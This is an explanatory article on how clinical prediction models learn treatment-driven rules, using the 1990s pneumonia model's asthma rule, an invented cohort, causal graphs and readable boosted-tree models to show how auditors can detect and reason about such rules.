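# Causal and counterfactual tests for treatment-driven rules in clinical prediction models

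## What a treatment-driven rule is, and the pneumonia model that learned one

A clinical prediction model uses recorded facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and existing diseases, to estimate the chance of an outcome like death in hospital, a heart attack within ten years or readmission within a month. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients, and doctors use the estimates to decide who needs a bed, a drug or closer monitoring. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* gives the example of QRISK, a British score that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. National guidelines recommend that doctors consider a statin for anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%.

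A *treatment-driven rule* is a pattern that a model learns from patient records and that reflects how doctors treated the patients rather than how ill they were. Whether those patients lived or died depended partly on their illness and partly on their treatment, and a model that sees only their features and outcomes cannot separate the two. Where doctors treat a dangerous condition quickly and well, patients who have it may die less often than average, and the model will then count the condition as protective.

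Anyone auditing such a model has to distinguish *risk under current care* from *untreated risk*. Risk under current care is the chance of the outcome given the treatment such patients usually receive. Untreated risk is the chance of the outcome if doctors withheld a named treatment. An ordinary model learns risk under current care, but a doctor deciding whether to start the treatment needs the untreated risk. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia pointed out in *Treatment Drop-in* (2021) that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the score measures untreated risk.

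### The pneumonia project of the 1990s

The best-known treatment-driven rule comes from the Cost-Effective Health Care project, a group of physicians and machine-learning researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In the mid-1990s the group set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The potential savings were large. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an average cost of care 18 to 28 times higher for inpatients than for outpatients.

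The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients, using 46 findings per patient, and tested them on the other 4,352 (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*).

One of the eight was a rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how it worked. A program searched the training records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of these rules. When the rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction and chose the prediction with the larger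 total. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients classed as low risk. One rule set that met this target classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died.

One rule the system learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general, which no doctor would have written. Caruana, Lou and colleagues published the account of it two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Caruana had worked on the project's neural networks. The papers of 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the inputs but do not report the rule, so the story of its discovery depends on the memory of people who were there.

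The rule correctly described the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that it brought their death rate below the average. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to admission. In a system that weighs rules against each other, "asthma, therefore low risk" favors sending the patient home, without the care that had produced the low death rate.

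The intensive-care explanation is a clinical judgement, and nobody in the project reported testing it. In a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled the doctors saying that the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that most such patients "probably" went straight to a hospital bed or even to intensive care. None of the 46 findings used as model inputs records intensive care, so we can't use them to check the explanation, and other explanations of the pattern remain possible.

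After this discovery, the investigators rejected the neural networks, which were the most accurate models but which nobody could interpret. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. They knew of several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or dropping asthma from the inputs, but they worried about faults they had not seen. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended against admitting them. The investigators instead used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight and change its sign.

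Choosing a readable model over a neural network gave up little accuracy in this project. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On the project's second dataset, of 2,287 patients, Cooper and colleagues reported in 2005 an AUROC of 0.863 for the best neural network, 0.851 for the rule learner and 0.774 for logistic regression. The same logistic method had reached 0.828 with a smaller training set, and the investigators suspected that their way of selecting variables had hurt its performance. On the larger dataset, Cooper and colleagues had found in 1997 that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

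The investigators had also seen a deeper problem with the data. All 14,199 patients were inpatients, but the models were meant to help decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore stated an explicit assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They rejected a trial that would randomly assign patients to home or hospital as unethical, because it would send some severely ill people home. In 2005 they made a similar assumption and defended it partly on the ground that using the model would send home only patients at very low predicted risk, near 1%. This defence is reasonable against ordinary errors but fails against a treatment-driven rule, because the rule itself can put a well-treated patient into the low-risk group.

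Doctors still use inpatient deaths in this way. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presented a five-class score derived from 14,199 adult inpatients. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* recommends outpatient treatment for scores up to 90 and admission above that. The score's developers also validated it on a cohort that included outpatients, which partly answers the objection.

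### The 2015 re-analysis

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset with a better kind of readable model. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The investigators kept the original 46 features and the original split into training and test patients, and fitted a generalized additive model. This is a *glass-box model*, one whose contribution from each input a person can read directly:

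log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is a curve showing how much the value of input j adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score, and the last sum covers a few pairs of inputs that act together (ten in the pneumonia model). Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a reader can tell from the asthma curve alone whether having asthma raises or lowers the score.

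The model reached an AUROC of 0.857 on the test patients. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two less readable methods, random forests and boosted trees, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The gaps are small, but on this dataset the readable model performed at least as well as the others.

The asthma curve lowered the predicted risk of death, as the rule had twenty years earlier. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients reach care earlier and receive more aggressive treatment. They wanted further investigation before anyone edited the terms. That explanation calls for some caution in the case of chest pain, because Cooper and colleagues had listed the variable in 1997 as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can accompany the pneumonia itself.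 If both labels refer to the same variable, the finding concerns people whose pain may have brought them to hospital early, and is little evidence about heart patients already under a doctor's care.

An analyst can delete a suspect term from a model like this or redraw it by hand, but whether to do so depends on how the model will be used. Caruana contrasted the admission decision with an insurance company predicting deaths to set prices and reserves. The insurer should leave the asthma term unchanged, since asthmatic patients will continue to receive their usual care and die less often. For admission decisions, the term has to change. Deleting it treats asthma as neutral, which nobody believes. Redrawing it requires the risk asthmatic patients would have faced without the care they received, and the model does not contain that number.

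### An invented cohort of 10,000 patients

This example is invented so that the untreated risks are known. Imagine 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Doctors send 900 of the asthmatic patients and 900 of the other 9,000 to intensive care. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatic patients and 10% of the others would die. Intensive care multiplies anyone's risk of death by 0.3, which lowers these rates to 6% and 3%. Within each group, the patients who go to intensive care are no sicker than those who do not.

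| Invented cohort | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Received intensive care | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths with intensive care | 54 | 27 |
| Deaths without intensive care | 20 | 810 |
| All deaths | 74 | 837 |
| Risk under current care | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Untreated risk | 20% | 10% |

A model trained only on whether each patient had asthma and whether each patient died will learn the association in the second-last row. The odds of death are 74 to 926 with asthma and 837 to 8,163 without, an odds ratio of about 0.78, so asthma appears to be protective. The untreated risks give an odds ratio of 2.25, meaning that without treatment the odds of death are higher for patients with asthma.

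The reversal depends on how unevenly doctors treat the two groups. If a share *e* of a group receives intensive care and its untreated risk is *r*, its risk under current care is

(1 − e) × r + e × 0.3r = r × (1 − 0.7e)

For the asthmatic patients this gives 0.20 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.074, and for the others 0.10 × (1 − 0.07) = 0.093. If the share of asthmatic patients in intensive care fell below about 76% and the other group stayed the same, the model would correctly associate asthma with higher risk but still understate the danger. A treatment-driven distortion can do harm without reversing the sign of an effect, and such distortions are harder to notice.

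Dropping asthma from the inputs does not help much either. The model would then predict the overall death rate of 9.1% (911 in 10,000) for every patient, less than half the risk an asthmatic patient faces without intensive care. Caruana likewise warned that removing such variables does not solve the problem.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose the rule

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on patients left out of its training data. This detects a model that has fitted chance patterns in that data. It did not expose the asthma rule, because the Pittsburgh team split one set of hospital patients at random. The asthmatic patients in the test set had therefore received the same care as those in the training set, and the rule predicted their survival just as well.

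Testing two models on another 10,000 invented patients, from the same hospitals and under the same care, shows how badly the safeguard misleads. The first model gives asthmatic patients a risk of 7.4% and the others 9.3%. The second gives the true untreated risks, 20% and 10%. Among the asthmatic patients, the first model predicts 74 deaths and 74 occur. The second predicts 200, so its observed-to-expected ratio (observed deaths divided by predicted deaths) is 0.37, and an evaluator would conclude that it greatly overestimates their risk. The AUROC is about 0.51 for the first model and 0.49 for the second, which is slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The model with the dangerous rule therefore scores better on both measures, even though a doctor should consult the other one before withholding intensive care.

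Testing the model at other hospitals would not necessarily reveal the error, because doctors there also regard asthma as dangerous and treat patients accordingly. The error shows up when care changes, for example when doctors begin to follow the score. If the invented hospitals followed the first model and kept all 1,000 asthmatic patients out of intensive care, 200 of them would die instead of 74.

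### Potential outcomes and the two assumptions

Estimating untreated risk from records requires a way to represent what would have happened to a patient under care they did not receive. Statisticians use *potential outcomes*, which give each patient one outcome with the treatment and one without it, regardless of which occurred. For an asthmatic patient who went to intensive care and lived, the outcome with intensive care is survival, and the outcome without it can never be observed. Untreated risk is the average outcome without treatment over all patients of a given kind, including those who were treated.

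In symbols, let X stand for the recorded facts about a patient, let A be 1 if the patient receives intensive care and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies. Write Y(1) for the patient's outcome with intensive care and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The recorded Y equals Y(1) for patients who received intensive care and Y(0) for those who did not. Then, for patients with recorded facts x:

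- risk under current care is P(Y = 1 | X = x)
- untreated risk is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

The records give the first quantity directly. They give the second only under further assumptions, of which two carry most of the weight.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that treatment A is independent of the potential outcomes (Y(0), Y(1)) given the recorded variables X. Among patients with the same recorded variables, those who went to intensive care would have had the same risk of death without it as those who stayed out. The invented cohort satisfies this assumption by construction. Data from real hospitals tend to violate it, because doctors choose whom to treat partly by signs that are never recorded, and sicker patients are more likely to be treated. This is called *confounding by indication*. Suppose the 100 asthmatic patients left out of intensive care had been the mildest cases, and only 5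 of them had died. An analyst who took them as typical would estimate the untreated risk for asthmatic patients at 5%, half the figure for everyone else, and the test would wrongly support the rule that asthma lowers risk.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every kind of patient sometimes receives the treatment and sometimes doesn't: 0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs. Caruana gave an example of its failure in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records contain no patients with that condition who went without aspirin, so no model can learn the untreated risk from those records.

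When both assumptions hold, untreated risk follows in two steps:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0, X = x) = P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X = x)

The first equality assumes no unmeasured confounding, so untreated patients can represent everyone with the same recorded facts. The second holds because an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome without treatment. Overlap guarantees that such patients exist. In the invented cohort, 20 of the 100 asthmatic patients outside intensive care died, as did 810 of the 8,100 patients without asthma outside intensive care, giving the correct risks of 20% and 10%. The estimate for asthma depends entirely on those 100 people. If the doctors had sent all 1,000 asthmatic patients to intensive care, there would have been no untreated asthmatic patients from whom to estimate the risk.

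The Pittsburgh group was studying whether to admit patients, so the treatment was admission itself, and the 14,199 inpatients offered no overlap because all of them had been admitted. The project's second dataset did include people treated at home. Of its 686 test patients, the neural network recommended home care for 394, of whom 262 had in fact stayed at home and 132 had gone to hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how those 132 would have fared at home, but assumed that each would have had the same outcome. This is a stronger assumption than no unmeasured confounding, because it sets Y(0) equal to Y(1) for every one of those patients, meaning that hospital care made no difference to them. If the intensive-care explanation of the asthma rule is right, any asthmatic patient among the 132 is the kind of patient for whom hospital care did make a difference.

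## Stating what the score should mean and drawing the causal graph

An audit begins by identifying the decision the score will inform, because a number that is right for one decision can be dangerous for another. For the invented asthmatic patients, the 7.4% risk under current care is the right figure for forecasting next year's deaths, but a doctor considering whether to withhold intensive care needs the untreated risk of 20%.

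Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The risks of risk assessment*, recommend that developers write down the patients to whom the model will apply, the moment of use, the outcome and its time horizon, the predictors, and the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold. They call this description the prediction estimand. For the pneumonia problem, the patients might be adults who arrive at an emergency department with pneumonia and for whom intensive care is possible but not certain. The hospital would compute the score on arrival, before anyone has chosen a treatment, from facts known at that moment. The outcome would be death within 30 days, and the treatment condition would be no intensive care during those 30 days.

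When developers ignore treatment, high scores can mislead as well as low ones. A high risk under current care does not show that more aggressive treatment would help, because the model does not predict the risk under that treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues add that "current care" is often too poorly defined for anyone to know what "more aggressive" would mean. Ideally a doctor would have each patient's risk both with and without the treatment. Sometimes the untreated risk is enough, because a patient for whom it is low may not need the treatment however well it works.

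A model of risk under current care can still be useful. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) objected to the claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful, because such models aim to estimate the probability of an outcome from patient characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause it. This is a fair defence of a score used to counsel patients or plan beds, but it does not cover a score that doctors use to decide whom to leave untreated.

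### Four risks from one set of records

For many models, it is unclear how the estimated risk relates to treatment. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguished four things a model might be predicting when some patients start treatment after the prediction. They estimated all four for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, with death as the outcome and a kidney transplant as the treatment. In total, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, including 248 who died after a transplant. The models used only age and type of dialysis, and they were meant as an illustration, not for clinical use.

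The table gives their ten-year estimates for a 50-year-old on hemodialysis, next to the same four quantities in the invented cohort, where the treatment is intensive care.

| What the model predicts | Dialysis patient aged 50 | Invented, asthma | Invented, no asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, whether or not treatment starts (risk under current care) | 43% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Death or the start of treatment, whichever comes first | 95% | 92% | 19% |
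| Death before any treatment starts | 34% | 2% | 9% |
| Death if nobody received the treatment (untreated risk) | 59–62% | 20% | 10% |

Asthma appears protective in two of these rows and dangerous in the other two. The 2% in the third row is the most misleading figure. Only 20 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients die without being admitted to intensive care, because 900 of them are admitted.

The untreated risk is the only one of the four that an analyst can use at a hospital with a different treatment policy, because the other three become inaccurate when treatment decisions change. However, it is also the only one that relies on untestable assumptions about why patients received treatment. The range of 59–62% comes from four estimation methods, two of which weighted patients to account for changes in their health during follow-up. The close agreement is mildly reassuring, but all four methods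 used the same short list of recorded variables, so an unrecorded reason for transplanting healthier patients would have biased all four estimates.

Developers often pick one of these targets without meaning to. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. The developers of five models stopped following patients at transplantation, which implicitly targets the untreated risk. Three models counted deaths after transplantation, three excluded transplanted patients, and five were published without saying how transplants were handled. The developers of QRISK3, the current version of the British cardiovascular score, excluded people already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later. Someone's QRISK3 score may therefore be low because similar people in the data later took statins and stayed healthy as a result.

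### How to read a causal graph

Once the target is fixed, the auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables the analyst assumes affect which others. An arrow from asthma to intensive care means that asthma changes a patient's chance of being admitted there. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect. Three small arrangements of arrows account for most of what can go wrong, and the 2025 paper by van Geloven and colleagues gives a real example of each.

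A *mediator* lies on the path from a cause to its effect:

smoking → respiratory disease → death from COVID-19

In a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, smoking was associated with a lower rate of death from COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health leaves out part of the harm that smoking does. The investigators had warned against interpreting this association as causal, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

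A *common cause* affects two variables and makes them move together, even if neither affects the other:

blood pressure drugs ← earlier diagnosis of hypertension → cardiovascular disease

PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of over 400,000 people, uses blood pressure medication as an input. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes this medication a five-year cardiovascular risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. The prediction is higher with medication because people who take it more often have a history of hypertension, which raises their risk and which the model does not include. This confounding by indication means that the difference is not a reason for her to stop her medication.

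A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect:

obesity → heart condition ← other risk factors → death

In the general population, obesity may be unrelated to the other risk factors for a heart condition. Among people who have the condition, they are related, because a patient who is not obese probably developed it for some other reason, perhaps a genetic and more dangerous one. Several models built only on heart patients have therefore found lower mortality in obese patients, but gaining weight would not remove a thin patient's other risk factors.

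Adjusting for a variable removes a false association if the variable is a common cause, creates one if it is a collider, and changes which effect the analyst is measuring if it is a mediator. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, and the analyst cannot tell from a fitted model's output which one applies.

It is tempting to call the asthma rule an example of confounding, but in the strict sense it is not one. Intensive care does not cause asthma, so it cannot be a common cause of asthma and death. If the usual explanation is right, it is a mediator:

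asthma → intensive care → death

with a second arrow running directly from asthma to death. In the invented cohort the direct arrow raises the risk and the path through intensive care lowers it, for a net difference of −1.9 percentage points. With everyone kept out of intensive care, the difference is +10 points. Analysts of mediation call that second figure a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of one variable while a mediator stays at a chosen value, and van Geloven and colleagues drew the same parallel for untreated risk in 2020.

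Although the asthma rule arises through mediation, estimating that direct effect from real records introduces confounding by indication. The analyst must estimate the effect of intensive care, and the severity of the pneumonia affects both who goes to intensive care and who dies.

### Four routes by which care enters a model

**Care that improves the outcome** is the route shown in the graph above. The treatment need not be among the model's inputs, and in the Pittsburgh data it was not.

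Some models, such as PREDICT, include treatment as an input. Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by training only on untreated patients, but van Geloven and colleagues point out that this would again give about 11% for the woman above, because the untreated people in the data are healthier than she is. Training only on treated patients fails in the same way. A review of prognostic models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs, found that all 58 studies included only patients on the machine. Eleven of them still stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

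Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the order itself carries information about the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Every model also included age, sex and race. Results or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them.

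Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test ordered at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count from a 4 pm test (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients who seem well. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test at all was associated with survival. For 22 of these, such as cholesterol tests, patients who had the test ordered survived at higher rates, because doctors order these tests at routine checkups.

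The main comparison depends partly on repeat testing. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the result or its "high" or "low" flag for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or the day for 118. Whether the patient was in hospital at the time explained some of the effect of the hour, but not all of it, and they noted that some substances in the blood have a true daily rhythm. Such a rhythm can be hard to distinguish from a pattern in when patients are tested. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily cycle in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology, and reports that at least part of it came from more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

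In the causal graph, severity leads to the doctor's concern, which leads to the 4 am test, and severity also leads to death. Moving the test to the afternoon would not change the patient's risk of death. A model can still predict well from the hour of the test, as long as doctors keep ordering tests the same way. When the outcome is the diagnosis the doctor suspected, the model has *label leakage*, meaning that its inputs contain information that exists only because clinicians already suspected the outcome. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, are especially prone to it.

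**Outcome labels can depend on treatment.** Researchers often infer a diagnosis from billing codes, which depend partly on what the hospital did. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two resuscitation fluids, albumin and crystalloids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. Comparing coded patients therefore makes albumin look better than it is, and a model trained to predict the code will partly predict the choice of fluid. Some outcomes include treatment by design. One model of severe complications in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, counts transfusion, intubation or dialysis as an outcome, so its predictions depend on how readily doctors use these treatments.

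Deleting inputs can remove recorded treatments and test orders, but it doesn't correct for outcomes that care has improved or labels that care has helped define.

### The invented cohort, split by treatment

If intensive care is what makes asthma look safe, the obvious check is to compare patients who received the same care. In the invented cohort this works perfectly:

| Deaths in the invented cohort | Asthma | No asthma |
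|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 6% | 3% |
| Outside intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| All patients | 7.4% | 9.3% |

Asthma doubles the risk both inside and outside intensive care, but it is associated with lower risk when the two groups are combined, because most patients with asthma went to intensive care and most of the others did not.

The check works because, within each group, the invented doctors chose patients for intensive care without regard to how sick they were, which real doctors don't do. Suppose instead that asthma has no effect on death, and that 10% of patients in both groups have severe pneumonia, which the records do not show. Without intensive care, 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild cases would die, so the untreated risk is 15% with or without asthma. Intensive care again multiplies the risk by 0.3. Doctors send 90% of asthmatic patients to intensive care regardless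 of severity, but among the other patients they send all of the severe cases and none of the mild ones.

In this variant, 4.5% of asthmatic patients in intensive care die, compared with 18% of the other patients there. Outside intensive care, the rates are 15% and 10%. Asthma now seems strongly protective in intensive care and harmful outside it, although it has no effect in either group. Intensive care is now a collider because both asthma and severity lead to it. A patient without asthma who is in intensive care must be severely ill, while an asthmatic patient there may only have asthma. Splitting the records by treatment is safe only if the analyst has also recorded the reasons for treatment that affect survival.

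Intensive-care data could fit either explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a lower rate of death within 28 days than those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Patients having an asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, with a very wide interval of 1.35 to 11.97. The advantage for stable asthma persisted even though all the patients were in intensive care, which suggests that better access to intensive care is not the whole reason for the low mortality of asthmatic patients. But the variant above produces the same result with no benefit from asthma, because doctors admit asthmatic patients more readily. The investigators adjusted for other differences between the groups and calculated that an unmeasured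 factor would need a hazard ratio of about 2 for death to overturn the finding, but severity of illness could easily have an effect that large.

### Three rival graphs for the asthma rule

The Pittsburgh doctors attributed the asthma rule to better care. At least two other causal graphs produce the same low death rate in hospital records, but each of the three has observable consequences that the others lack.

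| Explanation | Graph | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Better care | asthma → intensive treatment → death | At equal severity on arrival, asthmatic patients receive more treatment, and their advantage disappears where doctors treat both groups alike |
| Earlier arrival | asthma → early arrival → milder pneumonia on arrival → death | Asthmatic patients come in sooner after their first symptoms, and die less often even when the count includes people treated at home |
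| Selection into hospital | asthma → admission ← severity → death | Doctors admit asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia, and the advantage disappears when the count includes people treated at home |

Earlier arrival and selection into the hospital would both lead us to expect milder pneumonia among hospitalized asthmatic patients, so we cannot use a severity score to distinguish between these explanations. We could distinguish between them by following everyone with pneumonia, including those who never reach a ward.

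The low death rate also appears outside Pittsburgh. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, used a database of all Swiss hospital stays from 2002 to 2010. They matched 2,700 pneumonia patients with asthma to patients without chronic lung disease who were the same age and sex and were admitted in the same month. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthmatic patients died, compared with 4.8% of the matched patients, even though the asthmatic patients had more other illnesses. The database had no information on intensive care, severity or medication, so the study could not test the better-care graph directly.

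Dusemund and colleagues indirectly tested whether earlier arrival explained the asthma result by looking at patients with heart failure, who are also closely supervised by doctors and should also seek help early. Those with pneumonia died more often than their matched patients (12.5% against 9.4%), so the investigators concluded that early attention was unlikely to explain the asthma result. They conceded that doctors may mistake pneumonia for a heart problem in these patients and treat it late. Heart failure may also be dangerous enough to outweigh any benefit of coming in early, so the test is weak evidence against earlier arrival as the explanation.

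A smaller study, *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014), did record severity. It followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over 12 years, 139 of whom had asthma. The asthmatic patients were nine years younger on average, had less severe pneumonia at admission and had more often used antibiotics (32% against 24%). These differences fit earlier arrival or selection. Mechanical ventilation was about as common in both groups, which does not support the better-care graph. Mortality was also similar, so the study did not find the low death rate, though with only 139 asthmatic patients it could have missed a real difference.

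Asthma may also protect people biologically. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, proposed that the overactive immune response in asthma helps to clear infections. They examined American hospital stays for pneumonia, urinary infections and skin infections. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) reports that the study included 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without it, and that the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 59% lower with asthma. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the risk was lower within each type of infection. The better-care graph does not obviously explain this, since a doctor's worry about asthmatic lungs would not clearly lead to fewer deaths from skin infections. Selection could more easily explain it, because doctors may admit asthmatic patients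 more readily for any infection. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, income, hospital location and other illnesses, but not for the severity of the infection on arrival.

Only one biological explanation for the lower COVID-19 mortality among patients with asthma has been tested directly, and it accounts for at most part of the difference. Some researchers suspected that eosinophils, white blood cells that are often elevated in asthma, were responsible. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) describes a study in which higher eosinophil counts were associated with lower mortality. After the researchers adjusted for these counts, patients with asthma still had about a third lower odds of death.

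All but one of these studies include only people who reached hospital. The exception, *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, followed a national cohort outside hospital and found more respiratory deaths among people with asthma than among controls, even in those without chronic obstructive lung disease (hazard ratio 1.53). This is consistent with a selection effect in the hospital studies, but the controls were not pneumonia patients, so the result does not show how asthma affects survival once someone has pneumonia.

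On this evidence, the low hospital death rate of asthmatic pneumonia patients is probably real in many settings, but the intensive-care explanation still rests mostly on anecdote. None of these results compares how intensively doctors treated asthmatic and other pneumonia patients who were equally ill on arrival.

What the hospital should do with the model depends on which graph is correct. If asthmatic patients have a lower risk because they receive better care, acting on the rule removes the care that made it true. If their risk is lower because they arrive early, the model underestimates the risk for an asthmatic patient who arrives late. Adding the severity and duration of symptoms to the inputs would largely fix that. If the rule results from selection, it holds among admitted patients but fails in the emergency department, where doctors have not yet decided whom to admit. If asthma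 itself helps people survive infections, the rule is correct and the hospital can keep it.

### Why the records rarely settle the graph

Computer programs can search data for causal graphs, mostly by checking which variables become independent once others are held fixed. Different graphs often produce the same pattern of independence. For example, in the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C, and the common-cause graph A ← B → C, A and C are associated until B is held fixed. Only a collider at B (A → B ← C) produces a different pattern.

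In the invented cohort, asthma, intensive care and death are all associated with one another, and each pair remains associated when the third is held fixed. Six different graphs, one for each order of the three variables, fit the data perfectly. Only one matches the order of events, since asthma comes before intensive care and intensive care before death. Timestamps in real records are less reliable. Agniel and colleagues note that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began.

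Knowing the order of events does not rule out hidden causes either. An unrecorded variable that influences both who goes to intensive care and who dies can reproduce every number in the invented table, even if intensive care saves nobody and the graph has no arrow from it to death. Data from more patients would not distinguish this graph from the one with the arrow, because both can produce the same table at any sample size.

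Methods for estimating untreated risk therefore mostly start from assumptions about the causal graph rather than discovering it. Of the 13 methods papers in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, four explicitly assumed that the causal graph was already available, and most of the rest assumed no unmeasured confounding. Van Geloven and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only the people who made the treatment decisions can verify the assumption that recorded baseline facts alone drove treatment. For the asthma rule, an auditor would have to ask the admitting doctors whether they sent asthmatic patients to intensive care because of the asthma itself or because those patients looked sicker, and what unrecorded information they used.

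## Searching a readable model for rules that contradict physiology

An auditor can draw a causal graph only for a rule that someone already suspects. The Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule because one of its eight methods happened to produce rules in words. A more systematic way to find suspicious rules is to fit a readable model to the same records, look at the curve for each input, and mark every place where predicted risk falls as the illness gets worse.

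### How boosted trees fit a risk curve

The readable model is usually a generalized additive model, as in the 2015 re-analysis of the pneumonia data. It has one curve per input variable, and a patient's score, in log odds of death, is the baseline β₀ plus the value read from each curve. In the pneumonia data the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a death rate of 10%. A curve value of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and a value of −0.22 multiplies them by 0.8. The curves can take any shape, with logistic regression as the special case where they are all straight lines, and the fitting method influences which shapes appear.

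The *explainable boosting machine* in the open-source package InterpretML builds its curves from small decision trees. All curves start at zero. The program calculates the gap between each patient's outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and the predicted probability, then fits a small tree to those gaps using a single input. A tree for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, might divide patients into three ranges and assign a constant to each. The program adds a small fraction of these constants to the creatinine curve, recalculates the gaps and moves on to the next input.

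This cycle repeats thousands of times. By default, when predicting a quantity, the program adds 1% of each tree, allows three ranges per tree and stops after at most 25,000 rounds, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025). *InterpretML* (2019) says that taking the inputs in turn with such small steps makes their order irrelevant and reduces the effect of correlations between them.

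A sum of such trees is a step function, so the curve can drop sharply between one value and the next. Splines, the traditional way to fit these models, join smooth pieces of curve and have to spread a sudden drop over the neighboring values. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared the two on intensive-care records. The tree-based curve for systolic blood pressure had dips in the risk of death near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg that the spline curve lacked. The investigators attributed these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these values.

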